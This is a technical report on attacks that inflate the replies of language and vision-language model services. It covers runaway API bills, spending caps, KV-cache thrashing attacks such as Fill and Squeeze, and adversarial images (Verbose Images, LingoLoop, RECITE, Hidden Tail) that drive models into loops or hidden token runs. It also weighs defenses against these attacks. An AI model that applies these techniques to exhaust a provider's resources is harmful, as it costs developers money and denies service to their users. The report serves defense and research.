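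The customer can also ask their bank to reverse the card payment. Google then reviews the dispute and sends the bank its decision. If Google rejects the claim but the bank returns the money anyway, Google Cloud records an overdue balance on the account, which can lead to restrictions on the service.

### Spending limits and alerts

Since refunds are unreliable, a developer has to stop the spending early. Many accounts let the developer set a monthly budget, but this might only trigger an alert. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes between a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, and a hard limit, which rejects further requests. An alert alone gives no protection until somebody reads it. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly limit that suspends API access for a workspace, the part of an account that a team or application uses.

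| Provider and control | What happens at the limit | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spend alert | Notification only | Requests continue |
| OpenAI, hard limit | Requests fail for the project or organization | Not instantly, with a small overrun possible |
| Google, Gemini project cap | Requests stop for the project | Delay of about 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud, alerts-only budget | Notification only | Requests continue |
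| Google Cloud, spend cap budget | New requests stop for one service in one project | Not instantly, and running requests finish |
| Anthropic, organization or workspace limit | Requests fail until the next month or a higher limit | No delay specified |
| Mistral AI, workspace limit | API access stops until the next month or a higher limit | No delay specified |

The customer normally pays for any overrun, as Stephen and Babar state directly for Google's project caps. The cost of a delay depends on the rate of spending. At $2,400 an hour, the maximum calculated earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra with a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, a ten-minute delay would let through $400 of spending. A small shop losing $10 an hour would overrun its limit by less than $2 in the same time. Batch jobs and long agent sessions can overrun Google's project caps further.

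Inflated replies can also push the bill past a spending cap that lets running requests finish. Google Cloud bills for those requests in full, and a reply that has only just begun when the cap takes effect could still produce tens of thousands of tokens. If 100 replies of up to 128,000 tokens each are in progress, the remaining output could cost up to $512 at Astra's price. An output cap therefore still limits the bill after the spending cap has taken effect.

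Users have reported larger overruns. In the forum thread *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, one developer reported charges of €1,006.55 against a €600 limit in May 2026. A ten-minute delay could explain this only if the account was spending more than €2,400 an hour at the end. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, an OpenAI customer reported that a project had spent $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap. These are individual complaints, and some may result from misunderstood settings, but they are a reason to test a limit before relying on it.

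The controls have also changed. When OpenAI introduced project caps in 2024, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed them as a way to publish an experimental demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular (Willison, in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*). OpenAI removed its hard caps earlier in 2026 and restored them on July 22, according to a blog post by the software company Torii. OpenAI now also lets customers set a hard monthly limit on an individual API key, according to its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. Google added spend caps to its general cloud billing in July (Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*). A developer who set up an account a year ago may have weaker protection than the current documentation suggests.

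Prepayment is a simpler limit. If an account holds $100 of credit and can't go into debt, an attacker can waste about $100. Automatic reloading removes this protection by charging the developer's card whenever the balance runs low. Anthropic keeps reloading the account until the customer turns the feature off. Google recommends automatic reloading to prevent interruptions, but lets customers set a monthly maximum on these charges. Without such a maximum or a separate spending cap, a prepaid account can lose nearly as much as one billed afterwards.

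Each provider also assigns accounts a maximum monthly spend, which may be far above what a small business can afford. Anthropic's caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its Start, Build and Scale tiers. Google's range from $250 to $100,000 or more. Google raises the cap automatically when an account moves to a higher tier, so a developer who wants a fixed budget has to set one separately.

### From a large bill to an outage

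Once an attacker has used up the month's budget, a hard spending limit protects the developer from further charges by refusing every request, including those from legitimate customers. The attack on the developer's bill then becomes a denial of service, even if the provider's servers are working perfectly.

Suppose the lamp shop limits its spending on GPT-6.2 Astra to $500 a month. An attacker who gets 32,000-token replies can reach that limit with 387 requests. If output is capped at 1,024 tokens, the attacker needs about 9,400 requests, and with ordinary 100-token replies, more than 31,000. Any legitimate use during the month reduces these numbers. If the shop reaches its limit on the third of the month, customers may have no assistant for the rest of it.

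Larger accounts can run out quickly too. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic allows organizations in its Start tier 100,000 output tokens a minute, which cost $4. At that rate, output alone reaches the tier's $500 monthly cap in about two hours. A Build account can spend three times as fast but has a cap only twice as high, so it would last 83 minutes. A Scale account would last more than four days. An attacker who also used the full allowance of new input tokens would cut these times in half. But Anthropic limits how sharply an account's use can increase, so an attack on a quiet account would start more slowly.

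The scope of the limit determines how much of the business stops. When a Google billing account reaches its tier's cap or its prepaid balance reaches zero, Google stops the Gemini API for every project on that account. An attack on a public demonstration could therefore disable an unrelated internal tool. An organization-wide limit at OpenAI has the same effect. Giving the public assistant its own project or workspace, with a lower limit, confines the outage to that assistant.

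The developer's software may make the outage harder to diagnose. When an account reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic returns the same general type of error that it returns for brief excess traffic, but with a more specific code inside it. An application that doesn't check that code might keep retrying for weeks, although no retry can succeed until the month ends or Anthropic raises the limit.

Raising a spending limit restores the service, but it also lets the attacker run up a larger bill. Google Cloud's caps are particularly risky because, after a customer manually lifts one, Google Cloud does not enforce it again that month unless the customer increases the amount. A developer who lifts the cap without first blocking the attacker therefore has no spending cap for the rest of the month. The service may also take up to an hour to recover fully.

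Some developers would rather accept the bill. When Google announced its account-wide caps, one customer asked why the company couldn't "just charge us and let us pay" (Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*). A day offline could easily cost more than a day of inflated replies if the assistant is a business's main product, and an alert with somebody on call to respond may be a better choice than a cap. The lamp shop can probably manage without its assistant for a few days. It can also avoid much of the problem by limiting each visitor's daily use, so that an attacker reaches the limit long before exhausting the shop's budget. That limit helps much less against a planted image, because the requests come from customers the shop wants to keep.

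## When one user's long replies slow down other users

An inflated reply can also make other users wait. They may notice a longer time to first token, which is the wait before a reply begins, or a longer time per output token, which is the average interval between tokens after that. How much one user's long reply affects either measure for others depends mostly on how the server groups requests and how much memory it has left.

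### Static and continuous batching

Static batching is the older way to process many requests in each decoding step. The server collects a group of requests, runs them together, and starts the next group only when every reply in the current one has ended.

Suppose a server handles 16 requests at a time. Fifteen need 100 tokens each, and the sixteenth needs 4,000. The short replies finish after 100 steps, but their slots stay empty for the remaining 3,900 steps, and new requests have to wait until the long reply finishes. At 35 milliseconds a step, a plausible speed for a small model, the wait could last more than two minutes.

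With continuous batching, the server updates the group after every step. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the server generates one token for each running request, removes finished requests, and fills the free places from a waiting queue. In the example, the attacker's long reply still occupies one of the 16 places for 4,000 steps, but each of the other 15 can serve 40 short replies in that time. The server therefore completes about 600 short replies instead of 15.

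*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this protects other users. Its experiments ran Qwen3-8B, an open text model with 8 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA L40S, a GPU with 48 GB of memory. The serving program was vLLM, which is open source and widely used, with a batch size of 16. When 50 to 75% of the requests were hostile and used LoopLLM, an attack that drives a model into repeating itself, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%, and their time per output token by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%.

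A bound explains the first figure. According to Wang and colleagues, one hostile request delays the average new request by at most the hostile request's prefill time divided by the batch size. If prefill takes 100 milliseconds and the batch size is 16, the delay is at most 6.25 milliseconds, whether the reply is 100 tokens long or 100,000. The bound assumes free memory and a server that is less than about 94% busy. If long replies filled all 16 places in the batch, a new request would have to wait for one to finish, no matter how much memory was free.

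The rise in time per output token has another cause. All the running requests share the memory bandwidth that the GPU needs to reread the cache at every step. Wang and colleagues approximate the time for one step as

step time ≈ a × cached tokens ÷ memory bandwidth + b,

where a is the amount of cache data per token and b covers work that doesn't depend on the length of the text. One user's long reply increases the number of cached tokens, so everybody's next token takes slightly longer.

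### What happens when the KV cache fills

Continuous batching frees a place in the batch when a reply ends, but GPU memory still limits how many tokens the batch can hold. In these tests, vLLM could use 90% of the GPU's 48 GB. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB, which leaves roughly 27 GB for the KV cache. At Llama-3.1-8B's 128 KiB per token, that is enough for about 200,000 tokens.

By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, the scheduler doesn't check the ones behind it. A one-line question can therefore get stuck behind a long document, even when there is enough memory for the question. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. It lasts until running requests free enough memory for the first in line, and the GPU may have plenty of unused arithmetic capacity meanwhile.

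When a running request needs memory for its next token and none is free, vLLM evicts a request, normally the most recently admitted one, and moves it to the front of the waiting queue. Older versions could copy the evicted request's cache to the computer's main memory and back. Newer versions discard the cache, so the server has to reprocess the prompt and everything the model had already written before the reply can continue.

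The user sees the text stop partway through. Recomputing it takes much less time than generating it did, because the work is the same as in prefill. The evicted request is also now ahead of all requests still waiting for a first token.

A server close to its memory limit can repeatedly readmit a request, recompute its cache, run out of memory a little later and evict something again. Wang and colleagues distinguish an idle server, which has free cache, from a saturated one, where new requests are stuck in the queue, and a thrashing one, which keeps evicting and recomputing.

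### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, to push a server into thrashing. Long replies first fill the cache, and further requests then keep it full enough that evictions recur. The attack assumes a default vLLM installation, where all customers share one cache, the server admits requests in order of arrival, and there are no per-customer memory quotas or input filters.

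For comparison, they tested three older attacks that try to lengthen replies regardless of the server's state. Besides LoopLLM, these were Engorgio, which suppresses the end-of-sequence token, and ExtendAttack, which gives a reasoning model long, needless sub-tasks. The table shows the average time to first token for ordinary users, in seconds, with each model on a single GPU.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
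|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain-language prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

With plain-language prompts, Fill and Squeeze raised the average wait for a reply to begin from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds on Gemma3-12B. On Qwen3-8B, the longest 1% of waits were about 400 seconds or more. Once a reply began, it arrived at about 5 tokens a second instead of 29. The attack took 180 requests and cost an estimated 75 cents.

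In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, the delay depended heavily on available memory. The full attack produced an average wait of 12.1 seconds, while filling the cache without the second stage produced 3.6 seconds. The second stage alone, against a server with free memory, caused no evictions or delay, even after 3,462 requests.

### How the older attacks performed

Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks which only lengthen replies are "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems. Of the three such attacks tested, only Engorgio fits that description, leaving the wait close to normal on all three models. LoopLLM made users wait 12 times as long as usual on Qwen3-8B and 27 times as long on Gemma3-12B. ExtendAttack multiplied the wait by about 80 on Gemma3-12B and by more than 160 on the DeepSeek model, where it caused longer delays than Fill and Squeeze with plain-language prompts.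 On reasoning problems, the gap between those two attacks on the DeepSeek model was wider, at 11.0 seconds for ExtendAttack and 1.1 seconds for Fill and Squeeze.

LoopLLM had hardly any effect in the first experiment, on the same model and type of GPU, probably because the cache never filled. That experiment used a batch size of 16, and in another of the paper's measurements, 16 simultaneous requests never used more than about 9% of the cache. In the later test, LoopLLM caused 1,104 evictions, which happen only when the cache is full.

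An attacker can exhaust a small server's memory with enough long replies, without any special strategy. Fill and Squeeze exhausted the memory with fewer requests than LoopLLM on Qwen3-8B (180 against 295) and did far more damage, but the older attacks are "largely ineffective" only while the server has spare memory.

On SGLang, another open-source serving program, the older attacks sometimes matched or beat Fill and Squeeze. With Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM produced an average wait of 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds for Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves space for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so it can stop admitting new requests while some memory is still unused.

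Wang and colleagues reply that brute-force attacks generally need more traffic or money. The Gemma3-12B results support this only weakly. LoopLLM cost slightly more than Fill and Squeeze (99 cents against 86) but used fewer requests (262 against 340). Engorgio, which had failed on vLLM, cost 85 cents and produced a 201-second wait.

### Slower service with memory to spare

Chatter Attack seems to contradict the idea that free memory protects other users. Miao and colleagues ran their own service, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model under vLLM on one NVIDIA A800 GPU, and sent it 20 requests a minute. They report that the time to first token doubled or tripled when 10% of the requests were hostile.

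The summary table shows the delay before a reply begins rising from 22.4 to 40.1 milliseconds, an increase nobody would notice. Generation slowed from 78.8 to 60.3 tokens a second, which is still much faster than anyone reads. Fill and Squeeze, by contrast, made users wait for seconds or minutes.

Even so, a full cache can't explain the increase, because the cache was only 17.3% full. Wang and colleagues' first experiment probably also left most of the memory free, and the wait rose by less than 6%, compared with 79% here.

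The studies' different baselines may account for much of the gap. Wang and colleagues compared batches of the same size with different shares of hostile requests. In Miao and colleagues' test, the service was almost idle before the attack, which raised the number of running requests from 2.2 to 17.4. A new request has an idle GPU nearly to itself but shares each step with other requests on a busy one, so adding 15 ordinary requests might have slowed the service about as much as the attack did.

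The figure of 17.4 is puzzlingly high. Two hostile requests arrived each minute, and Miao and colleagues put the average reply to them at 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. At 60 tokens a second, each reply would take three or four minutes, so six to eight hostile requests should have been running at any time. Adding about two ordinary requests brings the total to ten at most. Some replies may have run longer, or the figure may come from a busy part of the test.

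The tests also varied the share of hostile requests. Even when only 1% of requests were hostile, or one every five minutes, the wait fluctuated noticeably. At the highest shares, replies to hostile requests took up the cache, and the server could no longer process ordinary requests efficiently. Extra load is enough to cause a small slowdown, but the severe failures in these tests occurred when memory ran out.

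*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested another text attack on a weaker server, which ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer GPUs released in 2018. The attack sent ten hostile prompts a minute, and replies could be up to 32,768 tokens long. After about 80 prompts, or about eight minutes, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

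Li and colleagues then tried lower output caps. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the service still slowed significantly with a cap of 256. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept it stable, but they reject that as too short to be useful. They take this as evidence that output caps are a poor defense.

The slowdown in the ThinkTrap test may reflect the server's limited capacity more than the attack. Ten 128-token replies a minute amount to about 21 tokens a second, and ten 256-token replies to about 43. If the server slowed down at 256 tokens because unfinished work was piling up, it could produce no more than about 43 tokens a second in total. The A800 in the Chatter Attack test gave each user more than that. In that case, ten legitimate users a minute, each asking for a couple of paragraphs, would also have overloaded the ThinkTrap server. It ran on the Transformers library, a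 general toolkit for running models, and software designed to serve many users would probably have done better.

### More GPUs

The most direct defense is a larger cache. Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting the model across two, four and eight L40S GPUs while keeping the attack equally strong. Waits were considerably shorter with four GPUs than with two, and the attack no longer worked with eight.

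Adding GPUs increases the cache more than proportionally, because the GPUs share one copy of the weights. For a model with 16 GB of weights, eight of these GPUs leave about 330 GB for the cache, roughly twelve times as much as one. But the operator would rent eight GPUs for a model that fits on one, and most of that capacity would go unused on a normal day. An attacker could also send more requests, and the experiment didn't test how many it would take to fill the larger cache.

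### Memory quotas for each customer

An operator could instead limit how much of the cache one customer may use. Wang and colleagues expect a strict quota to stop any single customer from filling it, although they didn't measure this. *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (2026) reports that neither vLLM nor SGLang has a setting for sharing the cache fairly among classes of users, so the operator might have to write the feature. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a design for a machine that several departments share, with a quota for each department and a smaller one for each user's session.

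Small quotas waste memory. If the operator of the 48 GB GPU described above divided its 200,000 tokens of cache equally among 100 customers, each would get 2,000. A photograph and question of 1,300 tokens would leave room for a reply of only 700, even when nobody else was using the service. Larger quotas avoid this, but a few customers can then fill the cache, and so can one attacker with several accounts.

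The closest measurement of the delay a memory quota might add comes from a privacy technique that keeps users' caches completely separate, so the server can't reuse stored results for text that several users have in common. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this raised the time to first token by about 50% on one large model and 118% on another. A quota limits how much memory a customer uses and needn't prevent this reuse, so it should add less delay.

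### Fair queuing

Fair queuing changes the order in which the server admits requests. Sheng and colleagues developed a version called the Virtual Token Counter. The server keeps a running total of the tokens it has processed for each customer, usually giving output tokens more weight. When a place opens, it admits a request from the waiting customer with the lowest total.

Suppose one customer has just received a 4,000-token reply and another asks only for 100-token replies. Ignoring input tokens, the second customer can receive 40 replies before their totals are equal. The server updates the totals as it generates each token, so it doesn't need to know in advance how long a reply will be. It also raises the total of a customer who returns after a break, so that customers can't save up priority by staying away. Sheng and colleagues prove that the difference in service between two customers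 who both have requests waiting stays within a fixed bound.

Fair queuing wastes less capacity than a limit on requests per minute, which turns customers away even when the server has room. But the original version never interrupts a running reply, so inflated replies that have already filled the cache keep their memory until they end. Wang and colleagues expect fair queuing to remove most head-of-line blocking, but running replies would still slow token generation for everyone. They also warn that an aggressive version could starve honest users who work with long texts.

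Li and colleagues tested a stricter variant against ThinkTrap, on a server with eight Huawei Ascend processors and a 70-billion-parameter model. After every 1,024 tokens, the server paused the reply and sent it to the back of the queue. This held off a single attacker, but several attackers acting together could still congest the queue. The pauses also frequently interrupted legitimate long replies, such as solutions to math problems, and made them take much longer.

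The scheduler could also skip a request that doesn't fit and admit a smaller one behind it. That would stop one large request from blocking the others, but the large request might wait a very long time while small ones kept taking the free space. Wang and colleagues also suggest evicting the request that uses the most memory, instead of the newest. This would evict attackers more often, but also legitimate customers with large requests, such as someone who had uploaded a long contract.

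### Output caps and other limits

Miao and colleagues tried a range of defenses on their test service, and the table shows some of the results.

| Setting | Requests running | Cache in use | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22.4 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defense | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40.1 ms | 60.3 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30.0 ms | 71.3 |
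| Rate limits for each user | 16.4 | 16.3% | 42.9 ms | 56.0 |
| Priority for trusted accounts | 15.6 | 14.0% | 27.0 ms | 56.3 |
| Early termination of suspicious replies | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68.0 ms | 44.2 |

The output cap removed more than half of the extra delay and most of the loss of speed. Rate limits did almost nothing, because the attacker had 20 accounts and sent few requests from each. Giving priority to trusted accounts shortened the wait but didn't make replies any faster once they had begun.

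Early termination apparently made everything worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this to new hostile requests taking up the capacity it released. But requests arrived at a fixed average rate, so ending some of them early should have reduced the number running at once. The table gives one figure for each setting, with no margin of error, so chance may account for some of the differences.

A cap of 8,192 tokens would also affect honest users. Without any attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 5,980 tokens per task on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, so some tasks probably needed more than 8,192. A shop's AI assistant that answers questions about lamps could use a much lower cap.

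When Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B, no attack lengthened the wait before replies began, which they attribute partly to a maximum context of 8,192 tokens. Llama 3.1 supports contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the lower limit was presumably a setting in the test, and other operators could choose it too. The limit didn't protect users completely, since under Fill and Squeeze the time per output token rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds, making replies take about two-thirds longer to write.

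### Images and larger services

All of these attacks used text. Each token a model generates takes up the same space in the cache whether text or an image prompted it. A verbose image should therefore delay other users about as much as a text prompt that produces an equally long reply, plus any delay from processing and storing the image's own tokens.

Searches of the research literature found no test of whether one user's long replies slow down other users. Studies of image attacks usually measure the attacked request itself. *ChronoPatch* (2026), for example, measures the length of replies to its altered images and the time and energy they take. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) uses the same measures and reports that its attack, which needs no access to the model's internals, makes replies about 80% longer on average. If an ordinary reply has 100 tokens, an 80% increase adds 80 tokens to a cache that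 might hold 200,000. An attacker would need far longer replies, or a very large number of requests, to slow down other users.

Ordinary images and videos can delay other users even when the replies are short, because the delay comes from encoding and prefill, before the model generates any text. Papaioannou and Doudali (2026), in *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand*, measured several VLMs on a server with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs. When the server handled one request at a time, the first token typically took 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for a text request, up to a second for a request with an image, and 1 to 10 seconds for one with a video. If the server admits requests in order of arrival, a quick text request may have to wait for another user's video to be processed.

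Some systems avoid this by dedicating certain GPUs to images. On the four-GPU server, that left 60 to 70% of total capacity idle. Papaioannou and Doudali instead built a scheduler that estimates how much time and memory each request needs before its first token and lets light requests go first. Heavy requests gain priority as they wait, so they eventually run. The scheduler reduced the average time per token, including the wait, by 5 to 30% compared with standard vLLM on four GPUs.

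Such a scheduler probably wouldn't detect a verbose image. The altered image has the same dimensions as the original, so the scheduler would estimate the same resource use for both, and that estimate doesn't include the length of the reply.

The searches also found no attack test on a large fleet of servers. The closest was Wang and colleagues' study of an industry partner's production service, which ran two copies of a 235-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs each. They observed the service without attacking it, to avoid disrupting real customers. Under the heaviest ordinary load, the cache was at most 63% full. Of nearly four million pieces of streamed text, 56 arrived more than a second after the previous piece.

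Replies that will reach 4,000 tokens hold about 2,000 on average while they are in progress, so roughly 100 of them at once would fill the cache of an otherwise empty 48 GB GPU. If a provider spread requests evenly over 1,000 such GPUs, an attacker would need about 100,000 at once. Ordinary traffic would lower that number because it already occupies part of the cache. With uneven routing, fewer requests could be enough to delay some customers, because a few servers could become overloaded while the rest still had free memory.

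## How far adversarial images lengthen replies when the attacker has the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can often find a small change to a photograph that keeps the model writing until it reaches the output cap. This is a white-box attack, which requires access to the model's internals, as open-weight models allow. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. Published white-box results range from a twofold to a 367-fold increase in reply length, and much of that range comes from differences in test setup.

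### How gradients change the image

A VLM computes its output with arithmetic, so one can calculate how a tiny change in any input number would affect any output number. These rates of change are called gradients. Developers use them to adjust the model's weights in training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image's pixels. For each color value, the gradient shows whether a slight increase would make the end-of-sequence token more or less likely. The attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that makes the token less likely, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Because the reply could end at any position, the calculation covers all of them. A limit, commonly 8 on the usual color scale of 0 to 255, keeps the changes hard to see in most photographs.

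### Verbose Images

Gao and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on large VLMs in January 2024, building on earlier attacks on small captioning programs. Their method suppresses the end-of-sequence token. It also increases the uncertainty of each generated word and the variety of the model's internal states, which leads the model away from the short caption it would normally write. They altered 1,000 pictures from each of two standard photograph collections, MS-COCO and ImageNet, using 1,000 steps per picture, a perturbation limit of 8 and an output cap of 512 tokens. The table gives average reply lengths in tokens.

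| Model | Parameters | MS-COCO, original | MS-COCO, altered | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 224 million | 10 | 319 | 10 | 268 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.7 billion | 9 | 227 | 8 | 251 |
| InstructBLIP | 7 billion | 64 | 140 | 54 | 132 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 7 billion | 45 | 321 | 41 | 321 |

Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on reply length. In the paper's headline results, altered images made replies 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. These figures are the average reply length for altered images across all four models, divided by the average for the original images. On MS-COCO, the multiples for individual models range from 2.2 for InstructBLIP to 32 for BLIP, and their average is 16.7.

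Results also vary from picture to picture. Replies tended to be either long or short, with few in between. Some images did not lengthen the reply, and others disrupted the model so badly that its reply was an apology and a refusal to describe the picture. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) later reran the attack on MS-COCO and found that reply length had a standard deviation of 56 to 252 tokens between images, depending on the model.

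Gao and colleagues also tested whether an image made for one of the four models works on the others. Images made for BLIP-2 lengthened MiniGPT-4's replies on MS-COCO from 45 tokens to 297, nearly as much as images made for MiniGPT-4 itself. Images made for BLIP lengthened BLIP-2's replies only from 9 tokens to 36. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both reuse parts of BLIP-2, which may help images transfer among those three, although images made for BLIP also lengthened MiniGPT-4's replies to 229 tokens.

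Two of the transfer results look wrong. Images designed for MiniGPT-4 supposedly made BLIP write 48.5 tokens in 10.2 seconds, but in the main test BLIP wrote 319 tokens in only 5.1 seconds. The transfer figures are close to MiniGPT-4's own results on unaltered pictures (45 tokens in 10.4 seconds), so they may come from the wrong model. The result for images transferred from InstructBLIP to BLIP has the same problem.

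### Driving the model into a loop

Fu and colleagues noticed that models often end a reply after punctuation and rarely after an adjective. LingoLoop therefore suppresses the end-of-sequence token most strongly where the model is most likely to stop. It also shrinks the numbers in the model's internal states, which they found goes along with repetitive text. They used 300 steps, a limit of 8, a cap of 1,024 tokens and 200 pictures from each collection. On MS-COCO, the average replies in tokens were:

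| Model | Original image | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 332 | 1,002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 395 | 1,020 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 346 | 798 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 362 | 554 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the time per reply rose from 2.2 to 32.9 seconds and the energy from 430 to 7,091 joules, roughly in proportion to the reply's length. (The paper's text gives some of the times as joules, but its table has them right.) LingoLoop drove two of the four models in this test to their generation limits, though Fu and colleagues write that it does so consistently.

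About three-quarters of LingoLoop's lead over Verbose Images on Qwen2.5-VL-3B comes from suppressing the end-of-sequence token evenly at every position, which isn't one of LingoLoop's new ideas. In a test on 100 pictures, Verbose Images produced 328 tokens and even suppression produced 844. Concentrating on the likely stopping points raised this to 927, and the full attack reached 1,024. Perhaps the push for varied text in Verbose Images works against it on newer models. On BLIP-2, however, Gao and colleagues found that the extra goals in Verbose Images nearly doubled the reply, from 119 tokens to 227.

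Fu and colleagues then made images with replies capped at 2,048 tokens and raised the cap without changing the images. On MS-COCO, replies averaged 7,246 tokens at a cap of 8,000, 13,163 at 16,000 and 23,845 at 32,000. The 367-fold figure comes from ImageNet, where replies averaged 23,055 tokens at the highest cap. At that cap, Verbose Images reached 4,668 tokens on MS-COCO and 8,433 on ImageNet.

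The loops last a long time, but many eventually end. Raising the cap from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens lengthened the average reply on MS-COCO by 10,682 tokens, about two-thirds of the 16,000 added, so roughly a third or more of the replies must have stopped before reaching the new cap.

RECITE, called RECALLED in an earlier version, directly aims to put the model in a loop. In *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Verbose Images, alter the picture until the model begins its usual answer and then repeats one word several times. After that, the model tends to keep repeating the word by itself. The team found that as the loop goes on, the repeated word becomes more probable and the next-best choice falls further behind, so the model becomes less and less likely to escape.

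The experiments covered seven models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and 50 pictures, with up to 1,000 attack steps. The attack that makes a model repeat a single word succeeded for 94% of images on average. Replies ran to about 2,000 tokens, close to the cap of 2,048, compared with normal averages of 34 to 197 tokens, depending on the model. A version that makes the model repeat a whole phrase succeeded for only 16 to 72% of images.

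The reported average lengths evidently exclude images on which the attack failed. On LLaVA-13B, the phrase version succeeded for 16% of images in a check that stopped at 500 tokens, but the reported average reply is 1,427 tokens. If the other 84% of replies ended within 500 tokens, the average for all images couldn't exceed about 750. If the successes averaged 1,427 tokens and the failures were as short as normal replies, the overall average would be about 257 tokens, which is 7.6 times the normal length instead of 42.

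### Tokens the user never sees

In *Hidden Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images so that the model first answers normally and then produces a long run of special tokens, the formatting markers that chat software usually removes before displaying a reply. This is harder to notice than a reply that repeats one word for several pages, because the user sees only an ordinary answer and a long wait. The extra tokens should still appear in the developer's usage count.

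Hidden Tail's images also have to work when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, as with an image planted on a public website. Hidden Tail used 40 questions to prepare each image and 20 different ones to test it. With replies capped at 2,048 tokens, the images lengthened Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies from 80 tokens to 1,543, a factor of 19.2. The user would see 160 of those tokens. A GPT model rated the visible answers about as highly as normal ones. The average time per reply rose from 2.7 to 49 seconds.

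The test used only ten pictures, with 5,000 steps for each and a limit on image changes of 64 instead of 8. With a limit of 8, the attack never reached the cap on reply length on Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Gemma3-4B, and reached it only 1% of the time on MiMo-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues apply the limit after the model's software has rescaled the image, so 64 probably means a smaller change to the actual pixels. Even so, an attack that hides the extra tokens and works with any question seems to require a much stronger alteration than one that simply makes the model repeat itself.

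### Copying the effect of a text prompt

The attacks described so far lengthen replies indirectly, by making the model's next words more repetitive or less likely to end the reply. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, optimize for length itself. Length changes in whole tokens, so gradients can't be used on it directly. They instead train a small language model by trial and error, rewarding it for prompts that make the target write more. They then alter the image so that the numbers the target's language model receives from it resemble those from the most effective prompt.

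This verbose-text induction attack made replies reach the 1,024-token cap every time on three of four models and 99% of the time on the fourth, in a test on 100 MS-COCO pictures with 5,000 steps and a limit of 8. The cap meant that no reply in this test could exceed 1,024 tokens, although *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of such attacks, credits the attack with more than 10,000 tokens from one query.

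Luo and colleagues call the attack "gray-box" because it uses the weights of the vision encoder and projector but not those of the language model. However, it also needs the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, which normally come from a small part of the language model's weights. An attacker on a closed service would have neither those weights nor the vision encoder.

### Why the reported multiples differ

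No attack can lengthen a reply by more than

largest possible multiple = output cap ÷ normal reply length.

Several of the headline figures are close to this maximum, so they mostly reflect the cap and the length of the original caption.

| Attack and model | Normal reply | Inflated reply | Cap | Multiple | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose-text induction, BLIP-2 | 8.4 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 122 | 122 |
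| Verbose-text induction, Qwen2-VL-2B | 158 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| RECITE (one word), LLaVA-13B | 34 | 2,021 | 2,048 | 59 | 60 |
| RECITE (one word), Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 197 | 2,022 | 2,048 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden Tail, MiMo-VL-7B | 324 | 1,831 | 2,048 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| LingoLoop, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 1,020 | 1,024 | 15 | 15 |
| LingoLoop, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, higher cap | 68 | 23,845 | 32,000 | 352 | about 470 |

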